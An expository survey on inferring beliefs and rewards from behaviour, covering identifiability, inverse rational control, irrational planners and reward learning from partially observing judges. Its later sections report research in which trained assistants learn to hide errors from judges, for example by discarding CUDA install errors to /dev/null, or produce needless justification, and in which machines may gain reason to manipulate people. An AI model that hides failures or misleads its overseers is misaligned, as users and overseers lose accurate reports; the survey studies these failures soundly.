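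Suppose someone can set the probability of an event anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, without effort or expense. If a bet makes them better off when the event happens, they will raise the probability, and if it makes them worse off, they will lower it. They switch between the two at bets that make both outcomes equally good. The observer can't see them changing the probability, but can see a sudden change in the rate at which they trade pounds received if the event happens for pounds received if it doesn't. This reveals the relative value of a pound in each case.

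The algebra gives the exact condition. An observer can multiply the probability of each state by some factor k and divide its utility by the same factor without affecting any bet. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, but if the agent has only one set of probabilities, many factors satisfy that. If the agent can reach both 1/4 and 3/4, the factors for the two states must satisfy

¼k₁ + ¾k₂ = 1 and ¾k₁ + ¼k₂ = 1.

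The only solution is k₁ = k₂ = 1, so the agent's beliefs are identifiable.

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, shows that this can fail when there are three states, even if the agent can influence all of them. Suppose a resident can lobby the council to dig up a street. She thinks the left-hand and right-hand streets are equally likely to be chosen, so lobbying raises both probabilities together. If each has probability p, the probability of no digging is 1 − 2p. Now multiply the probability for the left-hand street by 1/2 and the one for the right-hand street by 3/2. The total is

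½p + (1 − 2p) + 1½p = 1,

whatever p she chooses. Her bets are therefore equally consistent with thinking that the right-hand street is three times as likely to be dug up, and valuing a pound three times as much if the council digs up the left.

This is ruled out only if an agent can reach as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Sets are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The resident has three states but can reach only two such sets. Drèze knew of this condition, but he and Aldo Rustichini described it as the belief that one can influence the probability of every state. The resident believes she can influence the probabilities of all three states, but her beliefs still aren't identifiable.

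Baccelli also has a more philosophical objection. Each set of probabilities describes what the resident expects after a particular amount of lobbying. An observer who wants to know how likely she thinks digging is if she doesn't lobby can't tell which set to use, so the approach replaces one identification problem with another. It also could never distinguish the taxi user from the raincoat owner, because nobody can influence the weather.

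Influence is therefore enough only under stricter conditions than Drèze's description suggested. Tsakas's proxy needs the same sort of independent variation, but it leaves the agent's original belief unchanged.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Earlier, a walker who wrongly believed that roadworks often closed the right-hand street behaved exactly like one who disliked that street. This problem grows when behaviour takes many steps. In a task with ten states and two actions in each, a policy contains only 10 independent numbers, while the agent's beliefs about where each action leads contain 180, not counting the rewards. To infer both beliefs and rewards, observers have to restrict the forms that each can take.

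Inverse rational control is a method for telling an agent's beliefs apart from its wants. It assumes that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tests the method on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the colour on each box is an unreliable hint about whether it holds food. The animal can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle.

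The observer assumes that the animal understands the structure of the task, but doesn't know how quickly the animal thinks food appears or how much it dislikes pressing the button. In the test, food appeared in one box with a probability of 0.15 per step, but the animal believed the probability was 0.2. Food added 1 to the animal's reward, pressing the button subtracted 0.3 and each move subtracted 0.2.

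If the animal presses the button often, it may expect food to return quickly, or pressing may take it little effort. How quickly it expects food to return determines how fast its confidence grows after it empties a box, while the effort of pressing determines how confident it must be before it presses again. The colours also raise and lower its confidence at moments the observer can see.

To fit the model, the observer starts with a guess about the animal's assumptions and costs and uses it to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment. The observer then adjusts the guess to make the animal's choices more probable, and repeats both steps. Wu and colleagues recovered both the simulated animal's rewards and its assumptions about the task.

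Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to smooth movement and to agents whose noisy sensations the observer can't see. They first trained neural networks to act well under a range of assumptions and rewards, and searched that range for the combination that best explained a particular agent's movements. This also recovered the true assumptions and rewards of simulated agents.

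These tests show that the method works for agents that act sensibly on their beliefs, but they can't show that animals act this way. If an animal plans badly, the method can't represent this and will attribute the bad planning to false beliefs or unusual rewards.

### Why someone might throw short

Someone who keeps throwing a bean bag short of its target may believe that the target is closer than it is, or may find long throws tiring. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) studies when an observer can tell these explanations apart.

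In their model, the thrower gets a noisy impression m of the distance and combines it with a prior belief, which is what they expected before looking. The thrower then balances accuracy against effort by minimising

b × (miss)² + (1 − b) × (length of throw)²,

where b is the weight on accuracy. The best distance to aim for is

aim = K × b × μ₀ʷ × m¹⁻ʷ, with w = σ²/(σ² + σ₀²).

Here μ₀ is the centre of the prior belief, σ₀ is its spread, and σ is the amount of noise in the thrower's perception. K depends only on the amounts of uncertainty. The exponent w measures how much the thrower relies on the prior belief, and it rises as the view gets worse.

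Effort and belief affect the aim only through the product b × μ₀ʷ, so they are hard to tell apart for the same reason that probability and utility are. If w never changes, a lower μ₀ can always offset a higher b.

Changing how clearly the thrower can see breaks the tie. In one simulation, Straub and colleagues set b to 0.9, μ₀ to 1.5 and σ₀ to 0.2, and used noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, which give w values of 0.2 and 0.5. If an observer wrongly assumes that effort doesn't matter, so that b is 1, the observer needs a μ₀ of 1.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.89, to explain the throws made with the clearer view, and 1.5 × 0.9², or about 1.22, to explain those made with the worse view. Both estimates are too low, and because they differ, the observer can tell that effort matters.

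Straub and colleagues estimated both effort and prior belief precisely from 45 throws at each noise level, but their estimates from 90 throws at a single level were less certain and more strongly correlated with each other.

They also measured how badly an unknown cost affects estimates of the prior belief, using 100 simulated sets of throws for each cost function.

| What the thrower minimises | Average squared error in the estimate of μ₀ |
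|---|---|
| Squared misses only | 0.10 |
| Squared misses, with an unknown extra penalty for throwing too far or too short | 0.34 |
| Squared misses plus an unknown amount of effort | 0.77 |

The square roots of these errors are about 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, for true values of μ₀ between 2 and 5. The three rows aren't fully comparable because they use different cost functions. But the estimates of μ₀ also improved when Straub and colleagues kept the same cost function and gave the observer the true cost, which is more direct evidence that not knowing the cost made the estimates worse.

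With real people, nobody knows the true answer. For one person who threw bean bags, the inferred prior belief was close to the average target distance of 2.15 metres, as we would expect from someone who had learned the task. For one person who reproduced forces of different strengths, the inferred prior belief depended heavily on the cost function the researchers assumed. Using two noise levels should help, as long as the person's prior belief and costs stay the same when the view gets worse. They might change for someone who tries harder at difficult throws.

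### Tennis players and known rewards

The observer can also look for a task whose reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis servers by Anderson and colleagues (2025). The state is the score within a game, and the action is the direction of the serve. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

With these rewards, the expected return from serving in a given direction is the server's estimate of the probability of winning the game after that serve, so the server's choices are evidence about their beliefs. Anderson and colleagues also had to restrict the form of those beliefs, because even when the reward is known, a policy contains too few numbers to determine unrestricted beliefs.

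It is reasonable to assume that professionals want to win the game, and much safer than most guesses about what people want. But a server might avoid a tiring serve to save energy for the next set, or keep a surprising one for later in the match. The model would then underestimate how effective the server believes that serve to be.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

So far, the agents have chosen sensibly given their beliefs and wants, with perhaps some random error. Real people also forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks in consistent ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how well a person plans. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer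 sees only the policy p(R).

Someone who turns left every morning could be any of these walkers:

| Walker | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for left, 0 for right |
| Contrary | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for left, 0 for right |
| Automatic | Turns left whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The automatic walker's planner ignores the reward, so we could replace the zeros with any values, even a large penalty for taking the left-hand street, without changing the walker's behaviour. We can build a planner like this for any policy, so any reward function can explain any behaviour.

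This ambiguity is worse than those in earlier sections because observing the person in new environments doesn't resolve it. Suppose the council puts a toll on the left-hand street and the walker starts turning right. The walker may dislike paying and act sensibly, or may love paying and always do the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even though they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

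This could be disastrous for a robot that tries to help. If the true reward is any function R, the robot's regret is the best possible return minus the return it achieves. If the true reward is the opposite, −R, its regret is the return it achieves minus the worst possible return, with both returns measured under R. These two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one of them is half that difference or more. Whatever the robot does, its regret is therefore at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

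### Why simplicity doesn't help

The contrary and automatic walkers seem far-fetched, but a preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to reject them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, both far-fetched explanations are very simple.

Given any program for a planner and a reward, we can produce the policy by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The explanations in the table are the policy plus a short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does", so they are about as simple as any explanation could be.

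Simplicity can't reliably separate a reward from its opposite either, because negating both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and hardly changes the program's length.

The argument's last step is that a reasonable explanation of a real person's behaviour is more complex than the far-fetched ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to say how much of each price was a mistake. This takes information that isn't in the behaviour, and people disagree about how to make that judgement. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

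Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last part but don't prove it. The overall conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if reasonable explanations were as simple as the far-fetched ones, simplicity would still be no reason to prefer the reasonable ones.

A better objection is that small differences in program length can matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so 10 extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The proofs treat programs as equally simple if their lengths differ by no more than a small constant, but even that difference could make one explanation much more probable than another. However, those few bits depend on the programming language, and an observer who picked a language because it favoured reasonable explanations would already be using some standard other than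 simplicity to decide what is reasonable.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting the program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out the three walkers above but allow mixtures of them, such as someone who is automatic in some situations and sensible in others.

### Alice's poker hand

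Different combinations of beliefs and wants can also produce the same move. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, rather than fold and give up the hand.

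Perhaps Alice wants money. She looks at the cards, concludes that she will probably win, and calls. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. She looks at his confident manner, concludes that she will probably lose, and calls. Her rewards in these two cases are exact opposites, and so are her beliefs about who will win.

We could tell these two Alices apart by watching another hand. If Bob bet timidly and Alice again had excellent cards, the Alice who wanted money would still call. The Alice who wanted to please Bob would infer from his manner that he would lose, and would fold. But no number of hands would let us distinguish an Alice who wants money and plays sensibly from one who wants to lose money and always acts against her own wishes.

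Seeing how Alice makes her decision would provide more evidence. If her decision procedure takes the cards as input and calls when the estimated chance of winning is above one half, she seems to want money. If it takes Bob's behaviour as input and calls when the chance is below one half, she seems to want Bob. But drawing either conclusion requires knowing what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard with a human brain because its parts aren't labelled the way a programmer might label a variable "chance of winning".

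These questions matter in practice when the observer can influence the person. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. One explanation is that people always act sensibly, so the buyer must have wanted the product; another is that such adverts can override people's judgement, so the buyer may not have wanted it. Both explanations predict the sale. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may have a reason to manipulate people into pursuing things that are easy to get.

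### Adding assumptions about how people err

People often agree about what someone wants and what was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake.

In the Boltzmann formula, changing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the choice probabilities the same, so a contrary walker is a walker with a negative β. We can rule out contrary walkers by assuming that β is positive, which only requires that people choose better options more often than worse ones. But this weak assumption isn't enough to tell us which of someone's regular choices are mistakes.

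An observer can also describe particular mistakes in advance. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Their method could recognise that someone who keeps giving in to temptation may still want to resist it. An observer who allowed only for random errors would miss that. The approach works only for biases the observer has thought of.

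A researcher can learn about people's mistakes directly by telling them what each outcome is worth, as in the delivery-van game, and seeing where their driving falls short. The researcher can then use the planner learned from that driving to infer what the same people want in other situations. This assumes that people want what the researcher tells them to want, and that they make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. Knowing the reward also doesn't separate beliefs from mistakes. If a tennis player serves too often in a bad direction, they may overestimate their chances with that serve, or they may know better and serve there out of habit. Anderson and colleagues could infer the players' beliefs only by assuming that the players act sensibly on them.

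A more flexible approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adapts it to the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019), a promising first try. The planner is flexible enough to fit the behaviour with many different rewards, so the starting point acts as the normative assumption and partly determines which reward the method infers. This should work well for people whose mistakes are small departures from sensible planning. For someone who plans very differently, the method may find a planner that fits just as well and is closer to the starting point than the person's real one, but is paired with the wrong reward.

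## Allowing for a judge who sees only part of the behaviour

A judge can also be wrong about what happened in a clip. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges thought it was holding the ball and rated it well. An observer who assumes the judges saw the clip correctly will wrongly infer that they want the hand in front of the ball.

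The judges in this section don't see everything that happens in the environment. They may fully understand how it works, unlike the judge who thought that a robot could leave a grid on one side and reappear on the other.

### Guessing what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge of this kind. The agent goes through a sequence of states s, with true return G(s). The judge sees only some observations o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s|o), which gives the probability of each sequence that might lie behind them. The judge then values the observations at their expected return:

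perceived return = Σ B(s|o) G(s), with the sum running over all sequences s.

The judge's choice between two behaviours follows the usual logistic curve, with perceived returns in place of true ones. The judge's belief can be any set of probabilities, sensible or not.

Suppose a software assistant runs a job overnight. A clean run is worth 1 and a run with a hidden error is worth −1. Both leave a silent log, which makes the judge 80 per cent confident that the run was clean. The perceived return of either run is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

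Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a sequence as its perceived return minus its true return, or zero if the difference is negative. The underestimation error is the true return minus the perceived return, with the same minimum of zero.

| What happened | True return | Perceived return | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
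| Hidden error | −1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

If 80 per cent of silent runs really are clean, the average overestimation is 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 and the average underestimation is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the errors cancel even though the judge is wrong about each of these runs. More generally, if a share q of silent runs are clean, the net error is 0.6 − (2q − 1) = 1.6 − 2q, which ranges from −0.4 when every run is clean to 1.6 when none are.

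Being right on average doesn't help an observer who assumes that the judge saw everything. That observer infers the same return for both kinds of run when the true gap is 2, which is the most extreme form of shrinkage.

### How training upsets the balance

The two errors cancel only for a particular mix of clean and faulty runs, and training can change the mix. Suppose the assistant does 120 runs, of which 80 are clean and 40 contain an error. It hides 20 of the errors and reports the other 20. A reported error is worth −0.5, because the user can fix it. Of the 100 silent runs, 80 are clean, so the judge's confidence is exactly right.

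The developers now train the assistant to do whatever the judge prefers. A silent log gets 0.6 and a reported error gets −0.5, so the assistant learns to hide every error.

| | Half of the errors hidden | All of the errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs among the silent ones | 80 of 100 | 80 of 120 |
| Average perceived return | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Average true return | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Average overestimation error | 0.27 | 0.53 |
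| Average underestimation error | 0.27 | 0.27 |

It could get worse, because a silent faulty run scores as well as a silent clean one. This training therefore gives the assistant no reason to avoid errors. If every run went wrong silently, the judge would still perceive an average of 0.6, but the true average would be −1.

A judge who kept up with these changes would do better. Lang and colleagues prove that if the judge knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its consequences, the net error is zero. In the example, that judge would lower their confidence in a silent log to 67 per cent once the assistant hid everything, and would value the log at 0.33. But the judge would have to know about every change in the policy, and Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

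### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues name two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, usually the truly best policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if its average overestimation error and its perceived return are both higher. The assistant that hides all its errors shows deceptive inflation relative to the one that hides half. The definition concerns the effect on the judge and doesn't require the agent to intend it.

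Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. Suppose the assistant can follow a clean run with a long report proving it was clean, and having to read the report reduces the run's value to the user by 0.2. With the report, the run is worth 0.8, and the judge estimates this correctly. Without it, the run would be worth 1, but the judge would estimate only 0.6. Training therefore favours the report, which makes the judge's estimate accurate but leaves the user worse off. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

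They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on the judge's choices produces a policy that isn't truly best, provided that the truly best policy doesn't also look best to the judge. (They assume that each sequence of states always produces the same observations.) The proof is short. For any policy, averaging the errors gives

perceived return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error.

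The trained policy has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the left-hand side is larger for the trained policy, and the right-hand side must be too. This means that either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation because its perceived return is also higher, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification because its true return is also lower.

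When training misses the best policy in this way, the resulting policy's net error is further towards overestimation than the best policy's would have been. The trained agent can still look worse than it is. In one of the paper's examples, training settles on an action that is worth more than the judge thinks. An even better action was available, but it looked the same to the judge as a terrible one.

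The agent can also learn to hide something it didn't cause. In another example, the agent sometimes starts in a bad state, and training on the judge's choices can make it give up some reward to take a route that conceals where it started.

### Hiding an error message

In the paper's main example, the assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. It can add a few characters to the command to send any error messages to /dev/null, which discards them.

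Installing the drivers earns 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes being kept in the dark. After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. Let h be the judge's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The perceived return is then

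1 − h(5 + r).

A visible failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever h < 5/(5 + r). If r is 1, hiding looks better unless the judge is at least 83 per cent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

The table gives expected returns for r = 1 in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully 50 per cent of the time and the judge's suspicion is 50 per cent. In the second, it installs 10 per cent of the time and the judge's suspicion is 90 per cent.

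| Policy | Likely success: true | Likely success: perceived | Unlikely success: true | Unlikely success: perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When CUDA is likely to install successfully, the assistant should try it and show any errors, but it learns to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. When the installation will probably fail, the assistant should stop after the drivers. Instead it learns a behaviour called overjustification, in which it tries CUDA anyway because a visible failure at least proves that it isn't hiding one.

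Making the judge more suspicious helps only when the installation is likely to succeed. In that case, any suspicion above 83 per cent makes honest installation look best. When success is unlikely, no level of suspicion works, because trying to install CUDA and hiding errors always looks better than stopping. It leaves the same log as stopping when it fails, and occasionally produces a visible success.

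The judge also cannot always fix the problem by choosing differently. Suppose a thorough repair and a quick patch look identical when they work, and the thorough repair occasionally causes a visible crash but is still better on average. The judge has no way to reward the thorough repair, because preferring a result that looks finished to a crash favours the patch, which never crashes, and the opposite preference favours crashing. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that sometimes no rule for choosing between observations leads to the best policy.

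They also trained agents on the choices of simulated judges, and in the CUDA example the switch from hiding errors to showing them came exactly where the formula predicts. This checks only the mathematics, but Lang and Forré also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that language models trained on human feedback could mislead human judges who were short of time or expertise into thinking that answers and programs were better than they were.

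### If the observer knows what the judge believes

So far the observer has assumed that the judge sees everything. An observer who knows the judge's beliefs could instead look for returns that reproduce the judge's choices once those beliefs are taken into account. Lang and colleagues work out how much this recovers. The choices reveal every perceived return, up to a constant. They can't reveal any change in the true returns that averages to zero under each of the judge's beliefs:

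Σ B(s|o) G′(s) = 0 for every o, where G′ is the change.

The change must also be one that some set of rewards for states could produce. If zero is the only such change, the returns are identifiable up to a constant.

In the overnight example, we could add x to the value of a clean run and subtract 4x from the value of a hidden error. The perceived return stays at 0.6, because 0.8x − 0.2 × 4x = 0. With x = −0.5, a clean run is worth 0.5 and a hidden error is worth 1. So even an observer who knows that the judge is 80 per cent confident can't tell whether the judge prefers clean runs to runs with hidden errors.

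Adding an option that the judge can see clearly hardly helps. Lang and colleagues consider three actions, two of which look the same to the judge. The judge's choices show only how the visible action compares with the average of the other two. For either look-alike action, there is always a reward function that fits these choices and makes that action the best of the three, even if it is actually the worst.

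This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping because it leaves the best policy in doubt in the original environment, where potential shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies. Knowing the judge's beliefs can even lead to a worse choice. If the two actions that look alike to the judge are equally bad and the visible action is better, an observer who ignores the judge's partial view gets the right answer, while one who allows for it may pick a reward from the feasible set that favours a bad action.

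In other cases the ambiguity disappears. One of the installation examples involves the Python library NumPy. A successful installation leaves no message by default, so the judge can't tell a quiet success from an assistant that stopped early. But the return for stopping early is a sum of rewards for states that also occur in runs the judge sees clearly. The observer can work out that return from those runs and then calculate the return for a quiet success.

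Timing can help too. Lang and colleagues give an example with two hidden states that look identical but tend to delay the next informative observation by different amounts. To see how this works, suppose a short silence makes our judge 80 per cent confident of a clean run and a long silence only 50 per cent, and the length of the silence doesn't matter in itself. The judge values a short silence 0.6 above some visible outcome worth 0, and a long silence the same as that outcome. If c is the value of a clean run and f the value of a faulty one, then

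0.8c + 0.2f = 0.6 and 0.5c + 0.5f = 0,

which gives c = 1 and f = −1.

The observer will never know the judge's beliefs exactly. When the returns are identifiable, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. The size of the resulting errors depends on how much the judge's beliefs vary. If the observer takes the judge's confidence after a long silence to be 52 per cent instead of 50, the inferred gap between clean and faulty runs is 2.14 instead of 2. If the true figures were 80 and 75 per cent and the observer took the second to be 77, the same two-point error would give a gap of 3.33. An error in the other direction would make the inferred gap smaller than 2.

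Lang and colleagues also tested an observer who knew a simulated judge's beliefs, using four installation problems where ordinary training missed the best policy. The observer found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of these results to luck. In the fourth, the assistant kept suppressing errors. The judge could see when CUDA had installed successfully, but not whether the assistant would have hidden a failure. The judge's choices therefore determined only the average value of the two kinds of success, with and without errors suppressed, and the learned reward could still be higher for the first kind.

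### Beliefs about features

People don't really hold a probability for every sequence of events that could lie behind a log with thousands of lines. Lang and Forré propose describing the judge's beliefs by features instead. Each behaviour has some true amount of each feature, and the judge believes it has some amount, which may be different. The judge's rating is

Σ (believed amount of the feature) × (reward for the feature).

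An observer who knows the believed amounts can solve for the rewards and then apply them to the true amounts. With the robot hand, the good rating counts in favour of grasping, because the judge thought the hand was grasping.

In one of their examples, a judge rates computer programs and cares about security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One program has a vulnerability, but the judge misses it and thinks that none of them has one. The ratings therefore contain no information about vulnerabilities, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as one that penalises them. Adding a program with a vulnerability that the judge notices removes the ambiguity.

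The observer needs to know which vulnerability the judge missed. Suppose a valid program is worth 1 and a vulnerability is worth −4. The judge rates the program with the missed vulnerability at 1 and the one with the noticed vulnerability at −3. An observer who knows about the miss correctly infers −4 from the difference. An observer who assumes the judge noticed both vulnerabilities expects the two ratings to be equal. The best compromise is their average, −1, which puts the vulnerability at −2. If a judge misses half of all vulnerabilities, an observer who assumes the judge noticed them all will infer that they are half as bad as the judge thinks they are.

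An observer with the right beliefs can recover the return of every behaviour if each combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge believes they have seen. In another example, four well-chosen stories are enough to work out how much a child likes rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons.

The hard part is finding out what the features are and what the judge believes about them. As Lang and Forré point out, a single feature called "goodness" would fit any judge, but to say how much goodness each behaviour has, the observer would already have to know the answer. They show that the observer can use a richer description in place of the judge's exact features, provided that it can express everything those features can and the ratings leave no ambiguity in it. A richer description is more likely to include what the judge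 cares about, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the judge's own features would. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest taking the description from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI model. Nobody can tell from the theory whether such a model would capture what a tired judge overlooks.

### When the observer's own model is inexact

The observer may also have to reconstruct hidden events from a record, using an imperfect model of the environment. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the resulting error. Their observer learns a transition model and a model of how states produce observations, then uses both to update a belief about the hidden state after every step. In their setting, the judge's choices follow the correct beliefs, and only the observer's reconstruction contains errors.

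Slightly wrong models add a new error at each step, and the errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error in the belief after t steps is at most

c (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), with α = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂),

as long as α is below 1. Here c is proportional to the errors in the two models. The number κ₁ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the agent takes the same action from different states, and κ₂ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If κ₁ is 0.8 and κ₂ is 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c. Overlap between next states helps because the environment soon "forgets" which state it was in, so old mistakes stop mattering.

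If κ₁ is only 0.5, α rises to 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. It never applies where different states lead with certainty to different next states, as they often do in software. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments, so the errors may stay small there even without the guarantee.

The bound on the error in the learned reward has three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and it halves when that number quadruples. The second comes from the observer's mistaken beliefs, and the third from a term that keeps the calculation stable. For a given belief error ε, extra comparisons don't reduce the second and third parts. Their sum is roughly proportional to √ε, so the observer has to cut ε to a quarter to halve it.

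These worst-case bounds can be very loose. The first two parts contain a factor that grows exponentially with the largest difference in return that the observer allows for. If that difference is 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is a poor guide to how many comparisons an observer needs in practice. It also limits only the size of the error, not its direction, so the learned reward for any particular feature could be too high or too low.

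## Finding out whether the error runs high or low

Several common mistakes in reward inference make preferences look weaker than they are, but others make them look stronger, and some can do either. An observer who wants to correct an estimate has to know which mistake produced it.

Non-identifiability alone doesn't determine whether the observer's error runs high or low. The neighbour's walks fit both reward A, which gives −1 for turning left and 10 for walking on to the shop, and reward B, which gives 3.5 and 5. If A is the true reward and the observer picks B, the observer overvalues the turn by 4.5 and undervalues walking on by 5. If B is true and the observer picks A, both errors change sign.

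Whether the error runs high or low depends on the convention or prior that the observer uses to choose between rewards. For example, an observer who prefers rewards with a smaller sum of squares would choose B, because 3.5² + 5² is about 37 and 1² + 10² is 101. Some rules do err in one direction, such as the wide-margin methods that turn hidden ties into preferences.

### Assuming the wrong β

Assuming too high a β shrinks the inferred differences between rewards, and too low a β stretches them. For example, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the left imply a reward gap of 1.10 if β is 1, 0.55 if β is 2, and 2.20 if β is 0.5.

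If one value of β really applies to all the choices, every gap changes by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The error then matters only when the observer compares the rewards with something in other units, such as a toll. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers often leave β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, and often use the same value for very different tasks.

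Assuming the same β for different tasks can change which preference looks stronger. Suppose someone compares clips of a robot carefully, with a β of 2, but steers the robot clumsily, with a β of 0.5. An observer who assumes a β of 1 for both tasks will infer a reward gap of 2 from the comparisons when the true gap is 1, and a gap of 1.5 from the steering when the true gap is 3, so the preference that is three times as strong will look weaker.

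This error doesn't arise when two returns are exactly equal. The walker is then equally likely to choose either option whatever β is, and the observer infers a gap of zero whatever β they assume. Choices between tied options therefore can't be used to estimate β. A researcher who wants to measure someone's reliability has to offer choices in which one option is clearly better.

β can also vary from one pair of options to the next, for example because people look harder at some pairs than at others. Suppose options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. A judge pays close attention to B against C, with a β of 2, but glances at the pairs involving A, with a β of 0.2.

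| Pair | True gap | β | Share choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

With equal numbers of each comparison, the usual method ranks options by their average win rate. B wins 67 per cent of the time on average and A 57 per cent, so the observer puts B first, although A beats B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives such an example and shows that these reversals persist with unlimited data. A richer model doesn't fix this either, because the observer can learn only the product of β and the gap from each pair.

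The observer can at least tell that something is wrong, because under a single β the log-odds for A against B and for B against C should add up to the log-odds for A against C. Here the first two add up to 2.2, but the log-odds for A against C are 0.4.

### Pooling people who want different things

Suppose half of a town's walkers are indifferent between the two streets, and the other half prefer the left by 4. At β = 1 the first half turn left on 50 per cent of days and the second half on 98 per cent. In the notation of *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the pooled win probability is the average of the individual ones:

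p̄ = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)/n.

That comes to 74 per cent. An observer who treats the town as a single Boltzmann-rational walker infers a gap of log(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. The average gap is 2, so pooling understates it by nearly half.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Someone with a gap of 4 already turns left almost every day, so doubling that gap would hardly change the pooled share. Whenever individual gaps are spread symmetrically around a nonzero average, pooling makes that average look closer to zero.

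With a lopsided mixture, the inferred gap can have the wrong sign. If 70 per cent of walkers prefer the left by 1 and 30 per cent prefer the right by 4, the average gap is 0.5 in favour of the right. But the pooled share of left turns is 52 per cent, so the observer infers a slight preference for the left and undervalues the street that a minority strongly prefers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that the standard method combines people by average win rate, also called the Borda count, and not by average reward.

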